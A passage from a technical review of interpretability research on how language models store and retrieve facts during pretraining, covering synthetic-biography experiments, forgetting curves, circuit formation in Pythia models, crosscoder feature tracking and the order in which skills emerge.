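Locating a fact precisely is even harder. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments that changed a fact by editing weights somewhere other than where causal tracing had located it. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited weights stored the fact, since the edit may add a stronger signal that overrides the original.

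### Where the neuron-level explanation failed

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain the lookup neuron by neuron, as other researchers had done for simpler circuits. They reduced it to five MLP layers that took the summed tokens of a name as input and identified the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. They still could not work out how the reduced model's weights produced the answers.

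The representation of the sport improved gradually over several layers, and no single layer or small group of neurons did the lookup. Breaking the connections between these layers made the lookup fail, so the layers depended on each other and were not simply repeating the same calculation.

The difficulty may be partly that the facts are arbitrary. A circuit for closing strings can use one rule for every string, but nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball. Models may also store more facts than they have neurons, in which case each neuron has to help store many facts. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the early MLPs contain a lookup table with little further structure to interpret. They recommend studying the attributes that this table outputs and treating its internal workings as a black box.

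In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) took the reverse approach and developed a recipe for building MLPs that store chosen facts. They said it was still unclear how trained models store facts. Researchers therefore understand the retrieval route through a model much better than how it stores facts.

### Learning about invented people

Real training data makes it hard to study how models learn facts, because researchers rarely know exactly how often a model has seen a fact or whether it could have worked out the answer another way. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training models only on biographies of invented people.

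Each person had a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes, so no attribute could help predict another. The team wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute, such as "… holds a degree in …". For each person, they used 20 of these for training and kept five for testing, so in testing a model had to recall the fact in a sentence it had never seen about that person. Every sentence repeated the full name and mentioned the kind of attribute before giving its value.

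A model that knows the possible values but nothing about individuals has an average loss equal to the logarithm of the number of values.

| Attribute | Possible values | Loss without individual knowledge (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | about 74,400 | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Company | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 4.6 |

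The average is about 6.8 nats per attribute. A model can do better than this on the test sentences only if it has learned something about particular people.

The main model was a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings. It learned in three phases:

1. It quickly learned general statistics, such as which words can be universities, and reached the loss of a model without individual knowledge.
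2. Its loss on the attributes then stayed at this level for a long time, and it got almost no individual facts right.
3. It finally began to link people to their attributes, and its accuracy rose steadily.

The first phase resembles the early learning of word frequencies in ordinary pretraining. The plateau in the second phase lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which ranged from about 4,000 to 256,000. At 128 biographies per step, each person appears about once every 500 steps in a set of 64,000 people and about once every 2,000 steps in a set of 256,000. The plateau therefore lasts for roughly the same number of biographies per person.

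The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in transformers of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network. The plateau is therefore unlikely to come from one particular setting, but all of these models learned from the same kind of artificial text.

### Replacing the attention patterns

In the first phase, the model attends mostly to words like "degree" when it predicts an attribute, because these words narrow down the possible values. During the plateau, it attends more and more to the person's name, although accuracy hardly changes.

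Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this change causes the plateau to end. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, then restarted training from the original random weights. In the new run, they replaced the model's attention patterns on every training passage with those of a checkpoint, which therefore determined the positions each head attended to. The new model still had to learn what to copy from those positions, and it had to learn all its MLP weights.

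The new model had no plateau and began learning individual facts much sooner when it was given the reference model's attention patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau worked better than earlier ones. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the reference model was attending to words like "degree" instead of names at that point.

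This happens because errors have to flow backwards through attention. To store a fact, training has to change the MLPs at the name's position, but the error occurs later, where the model predicts the attribute. Suppose a head at that later position spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens. The last token of the name then receives only 2% of the gradient that passes back through the values the head copies. Most of the rest goes to words like "holds a degree in", which occur in many people's biographies, so the corrections for someone who studied statistics and someone who studied law partly cancel. If the head instead gives the last token of the name 80% of its attention, that token receives 40 times as much of this gradient.

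The circuit forms slowly because, as with an induction circuit, neither part helps much until the other is in place. Attending to a name is useful only once the name's position holds facts about the person, and storing those facts is hard without that attention. Supplying finished attention patterns removes this obstacle.

The experiment with supplied attention also helps explain why the plateau depends on the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues had suggested that a model may need several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. But the model with supplied attention had no plateau, even though it saw each person no more often. Repeated biographies therefore seem to matter mainly for forming the retrieval circuit.

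The experiment does not fully isolate that circuit, because it replaces every attention pattern in the model. The reference model had also trained on the same people, so its patterns could contain information about individuals. The team's direct measurements of attention are only correlational and do not capture what each head copies. They suggest that the heads that gather the parts of a name formed within a few hundred steps, long before the end of the plateau. The delay seems to come from the later heads that retrieve the attribute.

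### One retrieval circuit for many facts

If the retrieval circuit is shared across people, a model that forms it on a small group should learn about everyone else more easily. Zucchet and colleagues trained models on part of the population first and then on everyone, which let the circuit form while each person appeared often in the training data.

With 128,000 people, the best such model learned 94.9% of the attributes. A model trained throughout on 83,000 people learned 97.7% of their attributes, which would be only 63% of the attributes of all 128,000. The model that started with the smaller group must therefore have learned about many of the people added later, as expected if it used the same circuit for them.

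Making some people more common than others had a similar effect. The team drew the person of rank i with probability proportional to i^−α, and the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. But rare people then get fewer biographies, which slows the later learning of individual facts, so a uniform population works better if training is long enough.

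Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, disrupted stored facts more than the circuit that retrieves them. When the team fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, but its attention patterns barely changed. A simple network with one MLP layer and no attention forgot in much the same way, so overwritten MLP weights are a likely cause. Fine-tuning on people the model had already seen did not cause this rapid loss.

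### Confident errors about unknown people

The model also started to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 such people. During the plateau, its loss on them was about the same as on people in the training data. Once it began to learn individual facts, its loss on the unknown people rose above that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

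At first, the model gives everyone the same probabilities, such as 1 in 200 for each university. These are reasonable for an unknown person and give a loss of 5.3 nats. Suppose the model later gives one university a probability of 60% and divides the rest equally among the other 199. The loss is much lower for a person whose university the model has learned, if the 60% is on that university. For an unknown person, the favoured university is wrong 199 times out of 200, and the average loss rises to about 6.2 nats.

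Training rewards strong predictions after a familiar name, but in this experiment it never includes examples where the name is unfamiliar and the correct response is to fall back on the general probabilities. An MLP responds to any vector that partly matches its stored keys, and a new name often shares a first name or surname with people in the training data. The retrieval circuit then processes the resulting mixture of stored attributes like any other fact. Zucchet and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation for simple key-value memories, but did not trace individual errors to particular neurons.

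The model was, however, less confident about unknown people than about known ones. Its most probable answer had a lower probability, and its predictions were more spread out. A test based on confidence could therefore catch some of these errors. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work for models trained on ordinary text, which also mentions people about whom little is known and includes sentences that express uncertainty.

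### Small gains and forgetting

The invented biographies show how retrieval begins in a new model. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added invented passages to the training of OLMo models to measure how a model with a lot of pretraining learns a new fact. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars.

They resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. In one condition, the model trained on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, it trained on a different paraphrase each time, and in a third, it trained on the passage only once. After every step, they measured the probability of phrases from the passage in three kinds of test sentence: exact copies, paraphrases, and sentences that combined several statements from the passage.

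Each exposure raised the probability of the correct phrase within a few steps, and the gain then faded. The gain was largest for exact copies and smallest for sentences that combined statements. Forgetting roughly followed a logarithmic curve, so the model lost about as much of the gain between 10 and 100 steps after its best result as between 100 and 1,000.

Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on how much of the gain from each exposure remains at the next. In a simplified example, each exposure adds 0.3 nats to the log-probability of the correct answer, and the model keeps a fixed share of its total gain until the next exposure.

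| Share kept until the next exposure | Total gain after many exposures (nats) | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0% | 0.3 | 1.35 |

If a fact reappears only after the model has lost everything it gained from the previous exposure, the gain never builds up, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate a fact its learnability threshold. They estimated the threshold by extending the forgetting curves to the point where none of the gain would remain, but did not directly test whether a model can learn facts that appear at longer intervals.

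The gain per exposure did not increase between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, even when the team used the same learning rate for every checkpoint. If the retrieval circuit were still developing, one might expect later checkpoints to learn facts faster. The result fits a circuit that is already in place by 170 billion tokens, though the team did not examine the circuit itself. The smaller, 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned less reliably at the earliest checkpoint than later, so it may have needed more training to reach this stage. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one.

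Larger batches slowed forgetting. Reducing the batch from 2,048 to 128 passages increased the immediate gains but made the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, dozens of times shorter. A small batch gives the new passage a larger share of each update, but it also means many more updates over the same amount of text, and each can disturb what the model has stored.

### How often a fact appears

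If gains accumulate this way, a model should learn common facts before rare ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contained both its subject and its attribute.

Frequency and recall were only weakly related after 20 and 41 billion tokens. By 125 billion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the chance of correct recall was 0.95, and at 1.7 trillion tokens it was 0.93. English accuracy reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and then improved little.

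These correlations describe the share of facts recalled at each level of frequency, so they overstate how well frequency predicts whether the model recalls a single fact. For English, the cutoff that best separated recalled from forgotten facts was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so guessing that it recalled every fact would do almost as well. Counting documents is also a rough measure, because a document can mention France and Paris but not contain the fact that Paris is the capital.

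The model could recall some facts in languages other than English even when those facts were rare in those languages, mostly because they were common in English. This transfer happened mainly early in training and for relations involving names, which often look similar across languages. Most recall still depended on how often the fact appeared.

A model's size affects which facts it learns. When Yu and colleagues gave Pythia models false capitals for countries, larger models were more likely to give the stored answer instead. This tendency appeared first for countries common in the training data and extended to rarer ones in larger models.

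### How varied the wording is

Repeating a fact in the same words can teach a model the sentence without teaching it a fact it can use elsewhere. In the experiments with invented passages, exact repetition produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the experiment, both methods had produced similar improvements. For the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens, the rate of forgetting on test sentences copied exactly from the passages was 0.25 with repeated text and 0.21 with paraphrases (higher means faster forgetting). Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that their models needed some variety in the templates, and that changing the order of the sentences each time was crucial.

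Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, varied the context more systematically. They trained small transformers to associate 100 pairs of tokens, each representing a fact, in sequences built from ten artificial templates. A fact could appear in one to nine templates during training. They then tested each fact both in templates where the model had seen it and in templates where it had not.

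More variety in the training data slowed the learning of facts in familiar templates. Too little could prevent the model from recalling them in new templates, no matter how long it trained. Whether this happened depended on whether the templates differed in their surrounding tokens, in the positions of the fact, or in both. When training time was limited, intermediate variety worked best because the models with the most varied data had not yet caught up.

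The slowdown came from the output matrix, since greater variety no longer delayed learning when the team kept this matrix fixed and trained only the rest of the model. Failures in new templates had a different cause. Replacing either the token embeddings or the output matrix alone with a version trained on varied data did not restore recall, but replacing both helped. In these small models, wording therefore affects both how the model represents a fact's tokens and how it retrieves the fact.

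### Whether a fact becomes available to every task

A database can use the same entry for the capital of France to answer an open question, complete a sentence or check a statement. If a language model stored facts this way, a fact it could recall for one task would be available for every other task it could do.

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this prediction during the training of two OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the smaller model, they tracked 230 facts across 105 checkpoints and six tasks, including open questions, sentence completion and multiple choice. They counted a fact as available for a task when the average probability of the correct answer's first token, adjusted for guessing, was above 0.6, and a task as learned when at least a quarter of the facts were available for it.

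Suppose the model can answer an open question about the capital of France at checkpoint 20 and learns to answer multiple-choice questions in general at checkpoint 30. If both tasks use the same stored fact, the model should be able to answer a multiple-choice question about the capital of France by checkpoint 30. If it can't answer that question until checkpoint 45, the prediction is wrong.

The prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and task for the smaller model, and in 50.3% for the larger one. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the failure rates were 49.2% and 33.5%, but only about two-thirds as many combinations remained.

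These failures could occur even if the model stores one copy of each fact for all tasks, because some tasks may need a stronger association than others. A weak association may be enough to pick "Paris" from four options but not to produce it without help. The results partly fit this explanation. Excluding true-or-false tasks, facts that first became available in a task that required choosing or judging an answer were available on time in other tasks only 3 to 42% of the time. The rate was 40 to 90% for facts that first became available in tasks where the model had to produce the answer. Many of these facts still became available late in other tasks, so differences in difficulty may not fully explain the failures.

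Elhelo and colleagues also searched four other fully trained models for attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered for one fact in one task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing the components selected for a country's official language lowered accuracy on that fact by 29 to 89% in the chosen task, but by at most 8% in other tasks and on other facts in the same task.

This is evidence that tasks rely partly on different components, but those components need not store the fact. The search could select any head or neuron in the model, including late ones that turn a retrieved fact into an answer in a particular format. To test whether the selected components were sufficient, the team hid the subject's name and restored only those components' original activity, which recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. However, a late component that already carried the answer would also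 pass this test. The MLPs that process "France" could therefore still supply information for all the tasks, with different components using it.

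## The order in which abilities and their circuits appear

The Pythia models learn word frequencies first, then word pairs, then copying, and they keep learning individual facts long afterwards. This order has several possible explanations and may not hold in other models.

Three factors can affect the order in which abilities and their circuits appear. The first is dependence, where a circuit uses another circuit's output and so can only form after it. The second is difficulty, where some procedures take longer to learn even if they share no parts with others. The third is frequency, where a model first learns whatever improves its predictions on the most tokens. These factors are hard to tell apart because a difficult ability often builds on simpler ones and also comes up less often in text.

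### Four tasks in the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked four simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models. They measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" |
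| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" |

Patching every edge of every model at every checkpoint would take too much computation, so the team estimated each edge's importance from gradients. The method multiplies the difference in an edge's activity between the original and a corrupted input by the gradient of the model's performance with respect to that activity. For instance, if the activity would change by 2 and the gradient is −0.15, the estimated change in performance is −0.3. The gradient changes from one input to the other, so the method averages it over several points between them. The team then kept the highest-scoring edges and searched for the smallest set that retained at least 80% of the full model's performance.

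Larger models did not learn these tasks much sooner than smaller ones. On the pronoun task, all models above 70 million parameters learned at about the same rate. On the recipient task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. All but the smallest model reached about the same final performance, so these tasks may be too easy to benefit from extra size.

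The attention heads that support these abilities also formed at similar times. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Successor heads, which raise the score of "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday", developed at around the same time and contribute to choosing a later year. Name movers, the heads that copy the recipient's name, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens at every model size that learned the task, which the 70-million-parameter model never did.

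This agreement is imprecise because Pythia has only three checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, too few to show moderate differences between model sizes. The models also saw the same text in the same order, which could have aligned their timing.

The test for name movers also doesn't check whether a head attends to the right name. It passes a name's vector through the head's value and output matrices and checks whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens, which shows only whether the head would copy the name if it attended to it. A head could therefore pass before the model can do the task. This is consistent with Dahiya and Blondin's finding that the 160-million-parameter model still ranked the wrong name higher at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens.

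### Different heads, the same procedure

The heads that perform a role can change after the ability has formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 (counting from 0) became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

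Tigges and colleagues examined the recipient task in more detail to find out whether the procedure had changed too. The circuit at the end of training has the same three stages as GPT-2 small's: heads that detect the repeated name, heads that steer the name movers away from it, and the name movers themselves. In Pythia, the first stage uses induction heads and, in most models, heads that detect duplicate tokens. In the last stage, copy suppression heads also lower the score of the repeated name.

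At each checkpoint, the team measured what share of the total effect at each stage came from heads with the expected role. For example, if ablating all the heads that feed the name movers would change the logit difference by 2.0, and the steering heads account for 1.2 of this, their share is 60%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level, above 70% for the final stage and generally above 50% for the others.

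The team reassigned heads to roles at each checkpoint, so a new head could take over a role without lowering the share. The results are good evidence that the roles outlasted the particular heads that filled them. But at some stages nearly half of the effect came from heads without a known role, and what those heads did could have changed without affecting the totals.

The procedure was also similar across model sizes, though not identical. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, while larger ones did. In GPT-2, copy suppression heads hurt performance on this task by lowering the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they help. Larger models also had circuits with more components, and the correlation between circuit size and model size ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the four tasks. The team attributes the extra components to more heads sharing the same role,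 so a larger circuit does not necessarily perform a more complicated procedure.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Counting attention heads gives only a coarse view of training, because a single head can carry many kinds of information. Features are more specific, but they are hard to match between checkpoints because training can rotate a feature's direction, and a dictionary fitted separately to each checkpoint produces its own list of features with no shared numbering. A crosscoder solves this by fitting one list to all the checkpoints together.

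For each token of text, researchers record the activations a₁, a₂ and so on from the same layer at every checkpoint. The crosscoder combines them into one list of feature activities, f, and then uses this list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations:

f = σ(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + b)

reconstruction of aₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

Here σ is a nonlinear function that leaves most activities at zero, and b and cₜ are constant vectors. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix Eₜ and decoder matrix Dₜ. Column i of Dₜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and the column's length measures the feature's strength there.

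In its simplest form, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty. The penalty is the sum, over all features and checkpoints, of the feature's activity multiplied by the length of its decoder column. Shrinking a feature's column therefore lowers the total at checkpoints where the column doesn't improve the reconstruction.

Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activity of 2 on the word "teachers". This activity is the same for every checkpoint, but the decoder lengths, which are invented for this example, differ.

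| Checkpoint | Decoder length | Size of the feature's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Step 2,000 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| Step 143,000 | 1.50 | 3.0 |

These values suggest that the feature formed between steps 512 and 2,000 and kept growing. That conclusion is reasonable only if the length of a feature's decoder column reflects the feature's strength in the model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by training a simple classifier at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The classifier's error tended to be smaller when the decoder column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

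The crosscoder calculates the shared activities from all the checkpoints together, so the final model affects when a feature counts as active at step 512. An early, cruder version of the feature that is active on somewhat different words may therefore look weak or end up as a separate feature.

### Most features start near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on middle-layer activations from 32 checkpoints of the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features.

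Some features existed before training, since even random weights give different tokens different vectors. These features weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and peaked in strength at widely varying times.

Feature directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before this point was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, so a component that read the old direction would get almost no signal from the new one. The directions then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after the sharp change.

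Ge and colleagues interpret this as a change from a statistical phase to a feature phase. In the first, the model mainly learns word frequencies and word pairs, and its loss approaches the lowest level achievable with those statistics alone. In the second, it lowers the loss further by forming many specific features.

They supported this with a measure of how much room the features take up. If dᵢ is the decoder column of feature i at one checkpoint, the feature's dimensionality is

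|dᵢ|² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

where uᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. Two features of length 1 at right angles have a dimensionality of 1 each, for a total of 2. If they point in the same direction, each has ½ and the total is 1. In both Pythia models, the total over all features fell early in training and began to rise around the turning point. In the smaller model, it eventually reached about 70% of the number of dimensions available. This fits a picture in which the features from the random network get squeezed together to make room for new ones.

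The timing of step 1,000 is approximate, because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Two more 160-million-parameter Pythia runs with different random seeds had the same turning point, and in a GPT-2 model features also began to rise around step 1,000.

The two phases also overlap. In work by He and colleagues, a classifier could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly from the final residual stream of the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 512. Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetwork was still improving at about step 4,000. In each phase, one kind of learning accounts for most of the change, but the other kind also occurs.

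### Do complex features come later?

If models learn simple things first, complex features should peak later. Ge and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly chosen features that had formed during training. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate each feature's complexity, based on the ten passages where it was most active, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme shared across many contexts.

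The correlation between complexity and the time of the peak was 0.309. A correlation this large would rarely arise by chance with 100 features, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing (0.309 squared). Many simple features peak late and many complex ones peak early. The complexity ratings may be noisy, which would weaken the correlation, and they don't measure how hard a feature is to learn.

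A clearer order appears among features used for the same task. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". In the 160-million-parameter model, the first important features responded to plural nouns. Later ones marked the phrase between the subject and the verb, and features that detected the end of that phrase came last.

A model that can detect only whether the subject is singular or plural can do well on sentences where the verb comes straight after the subject. Detecting where the phrase ends helps with agreement only if the model can also detect whether the subject is singular or plural. We would expect this order if the second ability depended on the first, but longer sentences are also harder and less common, which could also explain the order.

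### Subject-verb agreement, from word pieces to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied agreement more closely in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, because accuracy or internal activity changed substantially between them. (They appear to count 2 million tokens per step, so 286 billion is the end of the run that other studies put at 300 billion.)

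Accuracy on subject-verb agreement was close to the chance level of 50% at 128 million tokens and above 90% by 4 billion. The accuracy curve had a smaller bend at about 1 billion tokens, which suggests that the model learned some kinds of agreement first. It learned to handle irregular plural subjects, such as "women", before it learned to handle sentences with a distracting clause between the subject and the verb.

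To find out which features mattered, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they set a feature to zero. They compared each feature's effects across three checkpoints by dividing the size of each effect by the sum of the three sizes. A feature with effects of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, for example, has shares of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The calculation ignores signs, so a large share could mean that the feature strengthened the preference for the correct verb or weakened it.

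| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied heavily on features for particular words and word pieces. By 4 billion tokens it was using features for whole groups of words, and new grammatical features kept forming after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy on a test can therefore stay the same while the model changes how it produces its answers, as happened when name movers replaced one another.

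The trend towards general features also appeared in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model over 3 trillion tokens of training. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, several features were specific to one language at 6 billion tokens, including one for main verbs in English. By 341 billion tokens, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many more of their most important agreement features. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer, and much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation.

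This sequence resembles the move from stored word combinations to general rules, but part of it may come from how people describe features. Bayazit and colleagues labelled features by reading the passages where they were most active, and found early features harder to interpret. An early feature with a complicated role could easily go unlabelled. The team also estimated causal effects from gradients and did not confirm every estimate by removing the feature.

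### Why induction features seem to appear so late

Ge and colleagues also searched the 6.9-billion-parameter model for features with familiar roles. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which become active when a pair of tokens is about to repeat, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens), long after induction heads form.

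| Sign of copying in Pythia | Step | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best induction head starts to improve (Aoyama and colleagues' law) | about 390 | 0.82 |
| A strong induction head is present (Xu, 1 billion parameters) | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| A feature for repeated passages is active at every checkpoint (Ge and colleagues, 160 million parameters) | after 2,000 | over 4.2 |
| Most induction features appear (Ge and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters) | 10,000–100,000 | 21–210 |

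These dates conflict only if they all mark the same event. The first is when a head starts to improve. Ge and colleagues give no numerical threshold for when an induction feature has appeared, and their statistics for features in general use the time when each feature peaks. A feature that starts to form at step 1,000 but peaks at step 50,000 could therefore look late.

An induction head can copy almost any token, while a feature is active only in particular circumstances, so one early head can supply information to many features that form later. A direction counted as an induction feature only if it was active on the first token of a repeated pair but inactive when the pair first occurred. A broad signal that the text is repeating itself might fail this test, even if it contributes to copying.

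The strongest evidence comes from features that replace one another during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long passages of repeated text, each of which appeared and disappeared abruptly and was present during a different part of training. When they searched for similar features in crosscoders of several sizes, they found that almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. Larger crosscoders divided the concept into more features, each covering a shorter period.

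A repeated-text feature that first appears at step 50,000 may therefore be a refined version of an earlier one. This probably explains much of the gap, although the takeover result comes from the smaller model and the late induction features come from the larger one. The step at which a feature first appears is thus not reliable evidence of when the model gained an ability.

### The order across model families

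Agreement among Pythia models is weak evidence for a general order because they share an architecture and training data. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared ten models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, which is that models learn skills in a stable order and learn simple skills before combinations of them.

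The team wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. Two simple tasks might be to turn "run" into "running" and to put a word in capitals, and the composite task would combine them to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The prompts included worked examples, and answers had to match exactly. For each model, the team recorded the first checkpoint where accuracy on each task passed a fixed threshold, then ranked the tasks in that order.

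With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean that two models learned the tasks in exactly the same order. The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about which person a sentence refers to, then to change case, then to change word form, and then to translate and do other tasks that require knowledge. Many of the composite tasks came last or never passed the threshold.

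The correlations dropped substantially when the team defined learning as reaching a fixed share of a model's own best accuracy. Suppose a weak model's best accuracy on translation is 10% and a strong model's is 90%. The weak model reaches half of its best at 5%, when it still can't translate, while the strong model reaches half of its best at 45%. A fixed accuracy threshold avoids this problem and is probably the better measure of when a model can do a task. But it also ties every task a model never learns for last place, so two models' orderings can match on the hardest tasks only because both models failed them.

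The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what the study can establish about early training. Each model had about 20, spread over up to a trillion tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints were typically tens of billions of tokens apart. Nearly all the heads that Tigges and colleagues followed would have formed within the first gap.

### Do composite skills need their parts?

In 54 of 76 composite cases, the composite task passed the threshold no earlier than the simple tasks it combined. In 19 cases it passed before one of them, and in three, all of which involved giving the first letter of a word, it passed before both. These reversals should not happen if a model could do a composite task only by running the circuits for the simple ones in turn, so at least some composite tasks must have another solution or be easier in the form the team tested.

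The 54 cases that followed the expected order don't show that composite tasks depend on simple ones either. Suppose a model can change a word's form with 85% accuracy and put it in capitals with 85% accuracy, and that the errors are independent. It would pass the 80% threshold on both simple tasks but not on the composite one, because it would get both steps right only 72% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also looked for the order inside the models, using function vectors, the internal vectors that represent a task. They predicted how accuracy on a held-out composite task changed during training by combining the accuracy curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar function vectors. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation in the held-out task's curve, depending on the model. The average error was 0.07 to 0.20 on an accuracy scale of 0 to 1.

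Using only simple tasks to make the predictions raised the error by an average of 0.135. The curves of other composite tasks therefore contain information that those of simple tasks lack, perhaps because combining steps is a separate skill. The method obtains a task's vector only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can't predict when a model will learn a task it can't yet do. It also doesn't identify the circuits, so tasks with similar vectors might use different components.

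### Copying, withholding and matching by class

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a sequence of this kind to particular mechanisms, using a task in which a model labels sentences with arbitrary words. If a prompt labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", a capable model labels a new complaint "bar", though nothing in its training data linked complaints to that word.

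In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, about 20 heads in the middle layers record the class of each sentence at the position of the label that follows it. About 90 heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with these records and copy the matching labels. Gao and Gao call these upper-layer heads readers. A reader works like an induction head, except that it matches the class of a sentence instead of an identical token.

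The circuit favours no particular label when none has occurred twice. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has repeated, and if none has, the reader heads put most of their attention on the start of the prompt, which serves as an attention sink.

The same procedure appeared in SmolLM3 and Llama models with about 3 billion parameters, although the number, position and strength of the heads varied. As in the Pythia models, the procedure was more consistent than the components that carried it out. When no label was repeated, the Llama model still gave a label 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

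Gao and Gao examined checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Copying a repeated label appeared first, followed by withholding an answer and then retrieving labels by class. The smaller model never developed readers that distinguish classes and never learned the task.

Gao and Gao explain this order by arguing that later abilities depend on earlier ones. Withholding is useful only when there is something to withhold, and reader heads can't match a class until other heads have recorded it. This is a good reason for copying to come first, but it doesn't explain why withholding comes before retrieval by class, since neither obviously needs the other. A small transformer that the team trained from scratch on a similar task developed the parts for retrieval, but it developed the mechanism for withholding only when the training penalised unwanted retrieval. The training objective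 therefore seems to affect this part of the order.

### Weighing dependence, difficulty and frequency

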